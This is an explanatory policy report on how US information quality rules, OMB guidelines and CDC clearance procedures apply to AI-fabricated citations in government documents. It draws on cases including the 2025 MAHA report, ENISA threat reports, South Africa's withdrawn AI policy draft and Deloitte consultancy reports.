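# Can Existing Information Quality Rules Catch AI-Fabricated Evidence in Government Policymaking?

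## What are the information quality rules, and what counts as AI-fabricated evidence?

Information quality rules are the requirements that United States federal agencies must meet for the facts, statistics and scientific findings they publish. The main one is the Information Quality Act (IQA), a short provision that Congress enacted in 2000. It works alongside rules on peer review and scientific integrity, and the general law under which courts review agency decisions. Most of this system took shape in the early 2000s, when disputes about government reports were mainly over how agencies had interpreted real research. Since 2025, disputes have also arisen over official documents that cite studies that do not exist, with signs that AI tools produced the references. One example is that year's Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) report on children's health.

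A hypothetical example, with fictional names, shows where each rule applies. An analyst at a federal health agency is drafting a report that recommends air filters for elementary schools. She asks a chatbot for supporting research and pastes its answer into her draft. The answer is a sentence stating that filters reduce asthma absences, with a footnote to Harmon and Ortega (2019), "Classroom Air Filtration and Asthma-Related Absence", in the *Journal of Child Respiratory Health*. In the example, the journal and two asthma researchers with those names exist, but nobody wrote the article.

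While she drafts, her agency's scientific integrity policy governs her conduct. Such policies forbid employees to make up results, which she has not knowingly done. Before releasing the report, the agency must check its quality in a step called pre-dissemination review. If the report counts as influential scientific information, meaning that it will have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions, specialists who did not help write it must also review it. Posting the report online counts as dissemination, so the IQA's standards then apply to its factual content, including the footnotes.

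Months later, a reader searches for the article, finds nothing and files a request for correction. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office in charge of the Act, accepts that such requests can concern statements of fact or errors in attributing them. OMB's *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2023) adds that an errata sheet will often be enough to fix the problem. If the agency refuses the request, the reader can appeal within the same agency by filing a request for reconsideration.

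The footnote matters only indirectly in court. Every attempt to have judges enforce the IQA itself has failed, according to *Information Quality Act*, an overview by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which studies how agencies work. But if the agency bases a regulation on the report, someone harmed by the regulation can challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) and cite the footnote as a reason to doubt the evidence.

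### A rider in a 700-page bill

The IQA is section 515 of a spending law, the Treasury and General Government Appropriations Act for fiscal year 2001. It appears in the U.S. Code only as a note under section 3516 of title 44. The first part ordered OMB to issue guidelines by September 30, 2001, for "ensuring and maximizing the quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of the information that agencies disseminate. The second part said those guidelines must require each agency to write its own guidelines within a year, give "affected persons" a way to seek and obtain correction of information that does not meet OMB's guidelines, and report to OMB on the complaints it receives and how it handled them. The Act does not define "quality," "objectivity," "utility," or "integrity," and it neither sets a penalty nor mentions courts.

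Congress left almost no record of what it meant by the provision. Copeland (2006), in *The Information Quality Act*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, found no hearings, debates or committee reports on it. It was part of a bill of more than 700 pages. Observers generally regard Representative Jo Ann Emerson as its main sponsor, though some press accounts credit Jim Tozzi, a former OMB official who headed the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, which received funding from trade associations and companies. A House committee had urged OMB in 1998 to write similar rules, but in April 2000 OMB told Emerson it was not convinced that new uniform rules would add much and said they could use up agency resources. Congress required OMB to write them eight months later.

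Businesses welcomed the Act. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce predicted "a revolutionary impact on the regulatory process". Environmental and consumer groups such as OMB Watch and Public Citizen expected industry to use it to flood agencies with challenges, which would tie up staff and delay health and safety standards. Both sides expected regulators and the companies they regulate to fight over what the science showed, which explains much about the guidelines that followed.

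### What the OMB Guidelines cover

Because the Act contains so little detail, the working rules are in OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002), which the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a part of OMB, oversees. In the Guidelines, quality covers objectivity, utility and integrity. Utility means usefulness to the intended users, including the public. Integrity means the security of information against unauthorized access or revision, which is narrower than its everyday meaning. A hacker who altered a table on an agency's website would compromise its integrity in this sense, but an analyst who put an invented footnote into her own draft would not.

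Fabricated evidence comes under objectivity, which has two elements. The agency must present information in an accurate, clear, complete and unbiased manner, and the information itself must be accurate, reliable and unbiased. As part of presentation, the agency must also identify its sources, as far as confidentiality allows, so that the public can judge them. The Harmon and Ortega footnote fails on both elements because it states something false and gives the public no source to judge. However, the Guidelines do not expressly require an agency to confirm that a cited work exists. They also let agencies generally presume that results are objective if they have been through formal, independent, external peer review, and OMB gives journal review as an example. An invented journal article can therefore look more reliable than it is, unless someone rebuts the presumption with "a persuasive showing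 by the petitioner".

How carefully an agency must check information depends on the stakes. OMB lets agencies weigh the cost of higher quality against its benefits. It sets a higher standard for influential information, for which outsiders must be able to see enough of the data and methods to redo the analysis. In an urgent situation, such as an imminent threat to public health, an agency can temporarily waive the standards. *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (Vought, 2019), a memorandum to agencies from OMB's acting director, restates this approach as "fitness for purpose." According to a footnote in the memo, the Guidelines apply to current and future forms of AI if agencies use them to create information that the government disseminates. The memo dealt with statistical models and machine learning, but its wording is broad enough to cover a chatbot that drafts a literature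 review.

The Guidelines apply only to information that an agency disseminates, which they define as "agency initiated or sponsored distribution of information to the public". An agency initiates distribution when it publishes its own work, or an outsider's work in a way that suggests it agrees. It sponsors distribution when it directs a third party to release information, or has the authority to approve the information before release. So an agency is responsible for bad references in a consultant's report if it publishes the report as its own view. The definition excludes work that federal scientists and grantees publish in journals as other academics do, as long as the agency does not adopt their findings.

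The definition has a long list of exclusions:

- distribution only to government employees, contractors or grantees, and the sharing of information within or between agencies;
- responses to requests under the Freedom of Information Act and similar laws;
- correspondence with individuals, press releases, archival records, public filings, subpoenas and adjudicative processes, the last being decisions about particular parties.

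Labelled opinions and hyperlinks to other people's material do not count as information. Because of the exclusions, nobody could use the IQA to get the invented study corrected if it appeared only in the press release announcing the air filter report, or only in an internal memo that persuaded the head of the agency. OMB left out adjudication because the parties already have ways to contest the evidence, which is reasonable. Some cases are harder to classify. Copeland recounts that in the first year agencies had to decide whether an employee's remark at a public meeting was a dissemination, and that the Forest Service refused to correct a guidance document on grazing permits because it was mainly for internal use and had gone to only a few members of the public.

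The IQA applies to agencies as the Paperwork Reduction Act defines them. That definition covers the executive and military departments, government corporations, independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Executive Office of the President. It excludes the Federal Election Commission, the Government Accountability Office, the District of Columbia and territorial governments, and government-owned facilities run by contractors, including some defense laboratories. It also doesn't cover Congress or the courts.

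### The neighboring rules

OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), issued in December 2004 and published the next month, requires agencies to have influential scientific information peer reviewed before they disseminate it. It sets stricter requirements for highly influential scientific assessments, which include those with a potential impact of more than $500 million in a year.

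Scientific integrity policies are each agency's own rules for conducting, reporting and using science honestly and for protecting it from interference. President Trump's May 2025 executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), directed agencies to update these policies around nine principles, including reproducibility, transparency and unbiased peer review.

The APA requires an agency making a regulation to publish its proposal, invite comments and consider them before it issues the final version. It also allows courts to set aside agency actions that are unlawful, unreasonable or unexplained.

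### Four kinds of fabricated evidence

AI-fabricated evidence is a source, finding, quotation or figure that an AI system invented and a document presents as real. It comes in four kinds, and the air filter report can illustrate all of them.

A *nonexistent citation* refers to a work that nobody ever published, such as Harmon and Ortega (2019). The footnote is more convincing because it names a real journal and real researchers.

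A *misattributed citation* mixes real and false details about a work that exists. Suppose Harmon and Ortega did publish a study of classroom filters, but in 2014 and in a nursing journal. The footnote sends readers to the wrong place, though a persistent reader will find the study. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between inventing a reference and misstating the details of a real paper. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes Ansari's analysis of 100 false citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, all of which had several details wrong. When enough details are wrong, nobody can tell which paper was meant, and the citation is no more useful than an invented one. An invented title can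 also appear with a real DOI, the permanent code that publishers give an article. The DOI then leads to an unrelated paper, and a checker who only confirms that the link works will miss the error.

An *unsupported citation* has correct bibliographic details but misrepresents what the source says. Suppose the 2019 article is real but reports airborne dust levels, not absences. A catalogue search would find nothing wrong, so somebody would have to read the article to catch the error. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), which sorts fabricated references by severity, classifies this as "content corruption", along with invented quotations from real papers.

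*Invented data* may have no citation. The report states that filters cut absences by 23 percent across 140 schools, but no one took the measurements. Since there is no reference to look up, a reader has to ask for the underlying data to expose the fabrication. The OMB Guidelines help with this only when the information is influential enough for the transparency requirement to apply.

Language models produce convincing false references because of how they generate text. A model learns from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which, and it builds its answer piece by piece from those patterns. Unless it is connected to a search tool, it has no catalogue to consult, so it answers a request for a citation by generating text that looks like one. Citations have a very regular format, and the model can fill each part with something likely. If the training text contained a famous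 paper hundreds of times, the most likely text is often the correct reference. If it contained little on the subject, the most likely text can be a blend of several references. Consistent with this, earlier research reviewed in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) suggests that models fabricate more on topics where their training data is sparse, and found that in economics reliability fell as prompts became more specialized. This is a concern for government reports, which often address narrow questions. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) examined fabricated references by hand and found author lists that recombined surnames from the right field, recognizable journals and conferences paired with titles that had never appeared there, and titles that nearly paraphrased real papers. Each element looks right by itself, and a reader who skims a bibliography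 checks little else.

### Honest error and selective citation

An honest citation error is a mistake in copying a real source, as when an official types 2016 for 2019 or drops an author, whereas a fabricated reference was never copied from any source. The two can look identical on the page, since a citation with the wrong year could be either. Distinguishing them takes the draft's history, which usually only the agency has.

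Under the IQA, a false reference falls short of the objectivity standard whoever or whatever produced it, and the person who asks for a correction does not have to show intent. Who produced the reference, and with what intent, matters much more under misconduct rules. The 2025 executive order defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them", and it excludes honest error from scientific misconduct. In the example, the chatbot made up the article and the analyst reported it, believing it was real. The definition does not settle whether failing to look up the article is an honest error. It is also unclear whether a footnote counts as "data or results", although the finding attached to it arguably does.

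Biased selection is a separate problem. Suppose the analyst finds eleven genuine studies of classroom filters, three of which report fewer absences, and cites only those three. Her footnotes are all accurate, but the report still falls short of the Guidelines, which call for a complete and unbiased presentation. To prove this, a critic has to know the literature and argue about how much weight the other eight studies deserve. Agencies tend to have an answer to such arguments. Copeland notes that, after the first year of the IQA, OMB reported that agencies had turned down most non-frivolous correction requests by defending their own interpretations as reasonable. An agency cannot defend a nonexistent article that way, and a reader can find that the article is missing without knowing anything about asthma. An agency has more room to defend an unsupported citation, because it can say that a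 generous reading of the study supports the claim.

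## What AI-fabricated evidence has reached government documents, and who found it?

The best-documented American case is the MAHA report, which the White House released on May 22, 2025. Within a week, reporters found nonexistent, misattributed and unsupported citations in it. Similar errors have turned up in documents from the European Union, South Africa, Australia and Canada.

### What the MAHA report was for

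President Trump created the Make America Healthy Again Commission by executive order in February 2025, with Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as its chair. An early copy of the White House's *The MAHA Report* (2025), with a draft stamp still on some pages, lists the other members. They included the heads of the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health; Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; and Russell Vought, the OMB director, who had signed the 2019 memorandum on the IQA.

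The order gave the commission 100 days to assess childhood chronic disease and 180 days to write a strategy, according to *The MAHA Commission Report bungles ‘gold-standard science’* by the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group that works on nutrition. The assessment names poor diet, environmental chemicals, inactivity combined with chronic stress, and too much medication as likely drivers of the disease. Its stated purpose was to provide "a clear, evidence-based foundation" for new policy. The assessment had no legal force, as the Brookings Register noted in *RFK Jr.’s MAHA report raises concerns about vaccines* (2025), but the commission planned to spend the next three months turning it into a plan for the rest of Trump's term. The strategy came out on September 9.

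Outsiders had little chance to check the evidence before the release. CSPI complained that the commission had apparently met only once, behind closed doors, and had not asked for public input. The report also had no methods section explaining how the commission chose its studies. According to The New York Times' *White House Health Report Included Fake Citations* (2025), reporters received an early copy with no citations.

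### What was wrong with the footnotes

The Washington Post reviewed a version of the MAHA Report with 522 footnotes and found that at least 37 appeared more than once. Nearly half of the footnotes had links, and at least 21 of those links were dead. Some web addresses contained "oaicite", a marker from OpenAI's software. The Daily Herald reprinted the Post's story as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*.

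Repeated footnotes alone are weak evidence of AI fabrication. In the early copy, footnotes 59 and 60 cite the same summary of a government survey of high school students, one for a statement about sleep and the other for one about sadness. The survey is real, and a careful author might have written out the reference twice. Dead links are also weak evidence, because websites often move their pages.

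The "oaicite" marker is much stronger evidence of AI use. Tuquero (2025) explained in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that ChatGPT users have reported seeing it in the chatbot's output. It appears in the early copy straight after the DOI in footnote 2, which cites a real 2020 Commonwealth Fund report on American health spending. So the marker shows that somebody pasted ChatGPT output into the reference list, but not which references are false.

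It is reasonable to infer, but not confirmed, that ChatGPT also invented the nonexistent studies. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn research, told the Times that the errors were typical of generative AI but that he did not know whether the government had used it. When reporters asked, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, referred them to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which did not answer.

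Staff or a chatbot with a search tool probably found most of the MAHA report's sources, since a chatbot writing the whole list from memory would likely have invented more. Reporters at first found seven invented sources among the 522 footnotes, just over 1 percent. George (2026), in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, cites a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o made up roughly one in five of its references. At that rate, the report would have had about a hundred invented sources.

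### How reporters found the nonexistent studies

NOTUS, a nonprofit news site in Washington, broke the story on May 29 with *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*. Its reporters spent five days going through the citations, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. They worked by hand, though GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, also scanned the report.

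One footnote credited the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes with a study of adolescent anxiety in *JAMA Pediatrics*. NOTUS emailed Keyes, who researches the subject but had not written the paper. The DOI did not work, and the cited issue of the journal had no article with that title. Tuquero repeated the checks and got the same results. Searching for the title also found nothing, and the volume and issue number led to an article with a different title and authors.

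Two more footnotes cited studies of drug advertising aimed at consumers. Neither study appeared in the tables of contents of the cited journals. Virginia Commonwealth University confirmed that Robert Findling, the psychiatrist named in one footnote, had not written the article. The other footnote named an "M. B. Shah", and NOTUS could find no ADHD researcher of that name on Google Scholar. When the reporters searched Google for the exact title of a study on asthma drugs, "Overprescribing of oral corticosteroids for children with asthma", the only result was the MAHA report. Harold Farber, the lung specialist listed as the study's first author, said he had not written it and had never worked with the other people on the author list.

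NOTUS counted seven nonexistent sources in the MAHA report. Tuquero's article says that four of the seven don't exist and that the report mischaracterized the other three, but NOTUS listed the mischaracterized studies separately. The BMJ's *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* says the Times found two more nonexistent papers.

Reporters found misattributed citations the same way, by comparing footnotes with the originals. The report cited a 2005 article in *The Lancet* on drug advertising. The New York Times found an article with that title, but it was an opinion piece by a different author, published in another journal five years earlier. The Post found a *U.S. News & World Report* article on school recess credited to two people who did not appear to work there, instead of its real writer, Kate Rix. CSPI found its own fact sheet in footnote 189, with the correct title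 and link but credited to two government departments.

NOTUS found unsupported citations mostly by asking the cited researchers. The report cited a review of antidepressants to show that therapy works as well as drugs, but Joanne McKenzie, a statistician who had worked on the review, said it did not cover psychotherapy. Mariana Figueiro said that her study of screens and sleep had tested college students, not children, and that the footnote named the wrong journal. The Times caught one error from the dates alone. The report attributed a 40-fold rise in diagnoses among children between 1994 and 2003 to the fifth edition of the American psychiatric manual, which came out in 2013.

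A nonexistent citation shows that nobody checked the evidence for a claim, but the claim may still be true. Keyes told the Times that her real research had found rising depression and anxiety among adolescents, as the report said. The report had put anxiety symptoms at 20 to 25 percent of adolescents and depressive symptoms at 15 to 20 percent, and the source that later replaced the invented study gave 21 and 17 percent. The statement that cited CSPI's fact sheet was also accurate. But the report cited only a nonexistent study for its claim that doctors overprescribe for 25 to 40 percent of mild asthma cases, and the White House later deleted those figures instead of finding a source.

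### The corrected versions

The White House had started correcting the report before NOTUS published. Earlier that week, five footnotes in the version on its website had notes about repairs staff had made on Tuesday, May 27, such as fixing links and authors' names. But all seven nonexistent sources were still there on Thursday. The edits may have been a response to reporters' questions, since NOTUS was already contacting researchers that week.

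Later that Thursday the White House posted a new version. NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Has Been Updated to Replace Citations That Didn't Exist* found that all seven sources were gone. Five had been replaced with completely different references, such as an article on a similar topic in place of the Keyes study, and two with real studies by the researchers named in the invented citations. The new version also dropped the notes about earlier corrections. The Post watched one "oaicite" marker disappear in the early afternoon and another, on a link to an article about baby formula, that evening. By the time NOTUS compared the versions again, the White House had edited or replaced at least 18 citations.

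Three of the new citations were also wrong, because they were to real studies that did not show what the report used them to show. The psychologist Pim Cuijpers told NOTUS that his own paper, which replaced the antidepressant review, covered only adults. Farber's real study replaced the invented one, but it examined a single Medicaid program in Texas with data from 2011 to 2015. He had told NOTUS before the change that using it to describe the whole country would take "a tremendous leap of faith". The third citation now gave the correct authors, title and journal for a study of school recess. The report cited it to show that recess had declined since the 1970s, but the study compared the classroom behavior of eight- and nine-year-olds who had daily recess with that of children who did not.

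As of June 4, the updated report still credited CSPI's fact sheet to the government. The epidemiologist David Michaels told NOTUS that noting corrections is basic practice at scientific journals. The White House noted its first corrections but stopped doing so as reporters found more errors, so readers could identify later changes only by comparing archived copies.

Officials called the problems minor. Leavitt said "some formatting issues" did not negate the substance of the report, and HHS spokespeople referred to "minor citation and formatting errors". An administration source told NOTUS that citation issues "happen all the time" and that nothing in the report had changed. Dead links and wrong issue numbers can fairly be called formatting errors, but seven sources that nobody had written cannot. The White House also did change some of the text. It deleted the asthma figures and rewrote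 a passage linking drug advertising to parents' "inappropriate" requests for antidepressants, which now said only that people believe such advertising encourages greater use of psychiatric drugs among adolescents.

### A check of 154 citations

Journalists had shown that the report misused some studies, but they relied mainly on researchers who happened to reply to them. In March 2026, four psychologists, including Marcus and Monaghan, published a systematic check, *Citation Accuracy in the Make America Healthy Again Report (MAHA)*, in the *American Journal of Bioethics*. They checked all 154 of the report's citations to peer-reviewed empirical studies, including analyses that pool earlier results, and excluded other sources such as commentaries and government documents.

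Two of the psychologists independently coded each citation, using a scheme that Cobb and colleagues had applied to psychology journals. An *accurate* citation gives a complete and correct account of the study. A *partially accurate* one leaves out context that would qualify the finding. An *inaccurate* one makes a claim that the study contradicts or that is unrelated to the study. The coders discussed their differences and used the milder rating if they still disagreed. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good agreement, but the categories still leave room for judgment.

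They rated 75 citations (48.7 percent) accurate, 48 (31.2 percent) partially accurate and 31 (20.1 percent) inaccurate. One inaccurate citation was for a claim that removing the tonsils and adenoids of children with sleep apnea "conferred no benefit in trials", but the cited trial had found improvements in sleep, behavior and overall health. The report also cited a study of vaccination errors, such as wrong doses and bad storage, to explain why health professionals do not report adverse reactions. A partially accurate citation was for a statement that food safety rules burden small producers, but the report did not mention that the study was about the Romanian meat industry.

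For comparison, Cobb and colleagues rated 81.2 percent of citations in major psychology journals accurate. In an earlier review of the American Psychological Association's court briefs, Marcus and colleagues found 6.9 percent of citations inaccurate, about a third of the MAHA report's rate. The coders who rated the MAHA report knew whose it was and were critical of its policies, which could have affected close calls. They posted all their ratings online, where readers can check them.

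Deleting nonexistent sources would not have fixed most of the errors the psychologists found. By their count, the White House had removed all but one of those sources, and the 31 inaccurate citations were to real articles. The study does not show what caused the errors. A chatbot summarizing papers it had not read could have produced them, but so could a hurried person who already knew what the report would conclude, and scholars miscited one another long before language models existed.

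### Cases outside the United States

Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, put the MAHA report alongside four other cases in a 2026 survey.

**The EU's cybersecurity agency.** In October and November 2025, ENISA, the agency that advises the European Union on cybersecurity, published two reports on current threats. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German public university, became suspicious partly because some passages seemed inconclusive. They clicked on the links in the footnotes, and many did not work. "All it would have taken was one click," said Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers. In one report, 26 of the 492 footnotes were wrong, according to the magazine *Der Spiegel*, as cited in heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. Links can break when websites reorganize, but one dead link to a Microsoft page had the name APT29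 in its address, and Microsoft calls that Russian hacking group Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft was unlikely to have created such an address, but a language model might well have used the better-known name.

*ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) was the October report. Most of its footnotes are web addresses without an author or title, so a reader has nothing else to search for when an address is false. In the acknowledgments, the authors thank networks of national officials and security teams for "valuable feedback and validation", but the report was still published with false links. ENISA admitted "deficiencies", blamed human error and said it had allowed AI to make minor editorial revisions. The corrected report has a log with two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026. Both read "References edited", without listing which references changed.

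In April 2026 ENISA adopted an AI policy that requires people to verify and proofread every public report before publication, including its references and footnotes (ENISA, 2026). Staff and contractors may not use AI to write significant portions of a public document, and they must acknowledge any use of it.

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on March 25, 2026, and the communications department published the 86-page document for comment on April 10, according to Steyn's *AI Hallucinations Have Moved From the Chatbot to the Cabinet Room*. The draft had taken years. *Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa's AI Policy Moment*, a Substack post by a participant in the consultations who writes as racheladamsward, describes extensive work with government, universities and industry. The civil rights group Article One then wrote that AI had invented at least six of the 67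 sources in the bibliography, and the news outlet News24 reported that several of the journals did not exist either.

The government withdrew the draft 17 days after publishing it. According to Rest of World, this was the first time any government had done so because of AI fabrication. The minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them, and he promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. The Next Web quotes him as calling the failure "not a mere technical issue". US officials had kept the MAHA report in place and described a similar failure as a formatting issue.

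**Consultants in Australia and Canada.** The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. In August 2025 the *Australian Financial Review* reported suspicions that the firm had used AI, and academics alleged that the report contained fake references and quotations. The next month Deloitte confirmed to the government that generative AI tools had caused errors in the footnotes and reference list. It published a corrected version and later refunded part of its fee.

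In November 2025, *The Independent*, a Canadian news outlet, found fake citations in a 526-page Deloitte report on health care for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte corrected and reissued the report. The province then changed its tender documents to require bidders to disclose all intended uses of AI and to reserve the right to use its own tools to assess the risks. In both cases, the government had paid an outside firm for research and learned of the fabrication from the press.

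George, who teaches international relations at Stanford, compared the MAHA report, the ENISA reports and the South African draft in Tech Policy Press in July 2026. She argues that in all three cases governments adopted AI faster than they adopted ways of checking its output. She also writes that dozens of MAHA footnotes carried the "oaicite" marker, but the Post reported it only in "some references", and its figure of 37 was for repeated footnotes. The comparison fits how the errors got in, since a few clicks would have exposed at least some of the false references in each document. The responses varied much more, from unannounced edits in Washington to a complete withdrawal in South Africa.

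### Who found what

Journalists, academics and advocacy groups found the errors in these cases, usually with tools that the people who wrote the documents also had. No official quality check discovered any of them. The closest thing to one, the White House's round of edits on May 27, missed the nonexistent studies.

The table shows only failures that became public. It omits fabrications that nobody has noticed and those that officials caught in drafts, which they have no reason to announce. Prominent documents attract reporters, and lawsuits can also bring scrutiny, as with the 2026 federal funding notices for teen pregnancy programs, but an obscure technical report may get neither. These cases therefore can't show how often official checks work or how common fabrication is.

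| Document | Date | Kind of fabrication | Who found it | By what method | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAHA report, United States | May 2025 | Nonexistent, misattributed and unsupported citations | NOTUS, then the Post, The New York Times and CSPI | Looked up titles, DOIs and journal issues; asked the listed authors | White House replaced the seven nonexistent sources within hours, then stopped marking its changes |
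| MAHA report, citations to empirical studies | Study published March 2026 | Unsupported citations: 31 of 154 inaccurate, 48 partially accurate | Marcus and colleagues | Two coders compared each claim with the study | Psychologists posted all their ratings online |
| Two ENISA threat reports, European Union | October and November 2025 | False web addresses; 26 of 492 footnotes wrong in one report | Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule | Clicked the links; spotted a name that Microsoft does not use | ENISA admitted errors, edited references and adopted an AI policy |
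| Draft national AI policy, South Africa | April 2026 | Nonexistent citations: at least 6 of 67 sources | Article One and News24 | Checked the bibliography | Government withdrew the draft |
| Deloitte report for the employment department, Australia | Exposed August 2025 | Alleged nonexistent citations and invented quotations | Academics and the *Australian Financial Review* | Academics' allegations and press reporting | Deloitte corrected the report and refunded part of the fee |
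| Deloitte health care report, Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada | Exposed November 2025 | Nonexistent citations | *The Independent* | Press reporting | Deloitte corrected the report; province required bidders to disclose AI use |

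## Does an agency's own review before publication catch fabricated sources?

Since 2002, the OMB Guidelines have required federal agencies to review the quality of information before they publish it. This pre-dissemination review could catch a nonexistent study in a draft, when it takes a few minutes to fix. But neither OMB's rules nor the review policy of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a part of HHS, requires anyone to open the sources a document cites. Reviewers who know a field may still notice an unfamiliar study and look it up, so review probably catches some false references. How many is unknown, because agencies do not publish what they catch.

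### What OMB requires

Under the OMB Guidelines, each agency must develop a process for reviewing the quality of information, including its objectivity, before disseminating it. Agencies must also treat quality as "integral to every step" of their work, starting when they create or collect the information. The process must let the agency substantiate what it has published, "through documentation or other means appropriate to the information". Each agency decides who does the review, what the reviewers look at and what record they keep.

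The duty to substantiate comes closest to a rule against invented sources. The agency in the air filter example could not substantiate its statement about asthma absences, because the only article cited for it does not exist. But the agency would discover this before publication only if someone tried to substantiate the statement, and an agency could argue that a reviewer's signature on a form was enough documentation.

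Vought's 2019 memorandum, M-19-15, gave agencies 90 days to update their guidelines around fitness for purpose. Because many agencies had copied OMB's general definition of influential information, he told them to list the types they produce and to give program managers specific guidance on how much review each type needs. Under the memorandum, information is influential if it is a principal basis for a decision, so that officials would struggle to reach the same decision without it.

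If the air filter recommendation depended entirely on Harmon and Ortega, the article would be influential, and the agency would have to hold it to a higher standard. If the article were one of forty footnotes, the agency could reach the same conclusion without it and would have less reason to check it. This is a sensible way to allocate reviewers' time, but it means they pay less attention to minor footnotes, and several of the invented sources in the MAHA report supported only a sentence or two. An agency can avoid the problem by treating a whole report as influential, footnotes included.

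The memo also covers evidence from outside the government that an agency adopts as its own, for example to support a regulation. If the information is influential, the agency must tell the public enough about the data, its scope and how it was generated for others to reproduce the agency's conclusions. An official who tried to do this for an invented study would soon find no data or methods to describe.

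Vought set a minimum level of transparency for the methods, parameters, algorithms and assumptions behind influential machine learning results. Agencies should also release any specialized computer code if the law allows, and publish enough documentation with each dataset for users to judge whether it suits their purpose. These requirements suit a forecasting model that an agency built itself but work poorly for a commercial chatbot, because the agency does not have the vendor's parameters and readers could not tell from a published prompt whether the sources in the answer exist.

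### How CDC clears a document

CDC calls its process clearance. The policy, CDC's *Clearance of Scientific Information Products Disseminated Outside of CDC for Public Use* (2005), was last updated in 2020 and was due for recertification by the end of May 2025. It covers manuscripts, guidelines, editorials, conference presentations and similar work by employees, contractors and guest researchers. Each of CDC's centers writes its own procedures within the policy. It also decides how senior the final reviewer must be, taking into account how visible, sensitive, complex and urgent the document is. The steps are:

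1. The authors and their supervisors prepare the document. They make sure that it rests on sound science and arrange a review by colleagues. If necessary, they also bring in an editor, a statistician or a lawyer.
2. The lead CDC author gets written agreement from the coauthors and uploads the document, with supporting materials, to a web-based system called eClearance.
3. Reviewers in the author's center, who must have up-to-date knowledge of the subject, judge whether the document is scientifically sound and useful. They label each comment "Required" or "Suggested", and the author has to respond to the required ones.
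4. The center's associate director for science approves the document. The last official to review it in the center also checks that the right people have signed off.
5. If the document touches on another center's programs, that center has ten business days to review it. If it neither finishes in time nor gets an extension, the first center may go ahead and record "no comments submitted".
6. CDC's Office of Science provides agency-level review and settles disputes that the centers cannot.

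Clearance should take 30 calendar days or less, including revisions, although long or complex documents may need more time.

None of these steps requires anyone to open the cited sources. The Harmon and Ortega footnote would most likely be caught in the colleagues' review or in step 3, if an asthma specialist wondered why she had never seen the study. But the footnote names a real journal and real researchers, and reviewers have a lot to read. In the year ending July 2021, CDC staff submitted 2,519 journal manuscripts to eClearance. Step 5 adds little protection, because a document moves forward even if a center never opens it. The CDC policy lets each center decide whether to add a reference check to its own procedures, whereas ENISA, in Europe, has added one for the whole agency.

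The policy is better suited to tracing an error afterwards. eClearance keeps the versions authors submit, and staff's work drafts are federal records, so an investigator might be able to tell when a false reference appeared. The history of a chatbot session is harder to recover. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), sent to agencies in August, explains how to decide whether prompts, outputs and audit trails are federal records. If they are, agencies may dispose of them only on a schedule the Archives has approved.

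Documents without scientific content go through separate communications or policy reviews, which the clearance policy does not cover. CDC says in a notice on its website that it sometimes uses generative AI to help create web pages, social media posts, fact sheets and graphics, and that its experts review the material "in every case". CDC does not explain in the notice what the experts check. The MAHA report was a White House publication, not a CDC product.

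### How false sources get into a draft

The simplest way for a fabricated source to enter a draft is for an employee to paste in a chatbot's answer, as in the air filter example. Fabricated sources can also come from contractors. CDC centers must make sure that work they commission complies with the clearance policy, but a reviewer of a consultant's report sees the finished text, not the searches behind it. Deloitte's reports for governments in Australia and Canada were published with false references.

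False sources can also come from the public, since many comments on proposed regulations cite research. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Of the 4,451 citations to research articles in those comments, 41.9 percent were to preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal has reviewed them. An official who cannot find a cited paper in any journal therefore cannot conclude that it is fake.

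The study did not measure fabrication, but it shows how much work it takes to trace references on this scale. Automatic rules and searches of scholarly databases left 2,714 citations unsorted. The researchers had an AI model, Claude Opus 5, search the web for each one. It classified about half with high confidence, and the researchers coded the rest by hand. An agency with a deadline and thousands of comments is unlikely to do this much work for every reference.

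A false source in a comment does the most damage if the agency adopts it as support for its own position, but officials often mention a comment only to explain why they rejected it. Tran and colleagues review earlier research by Love, who examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came without any change to the binding text.

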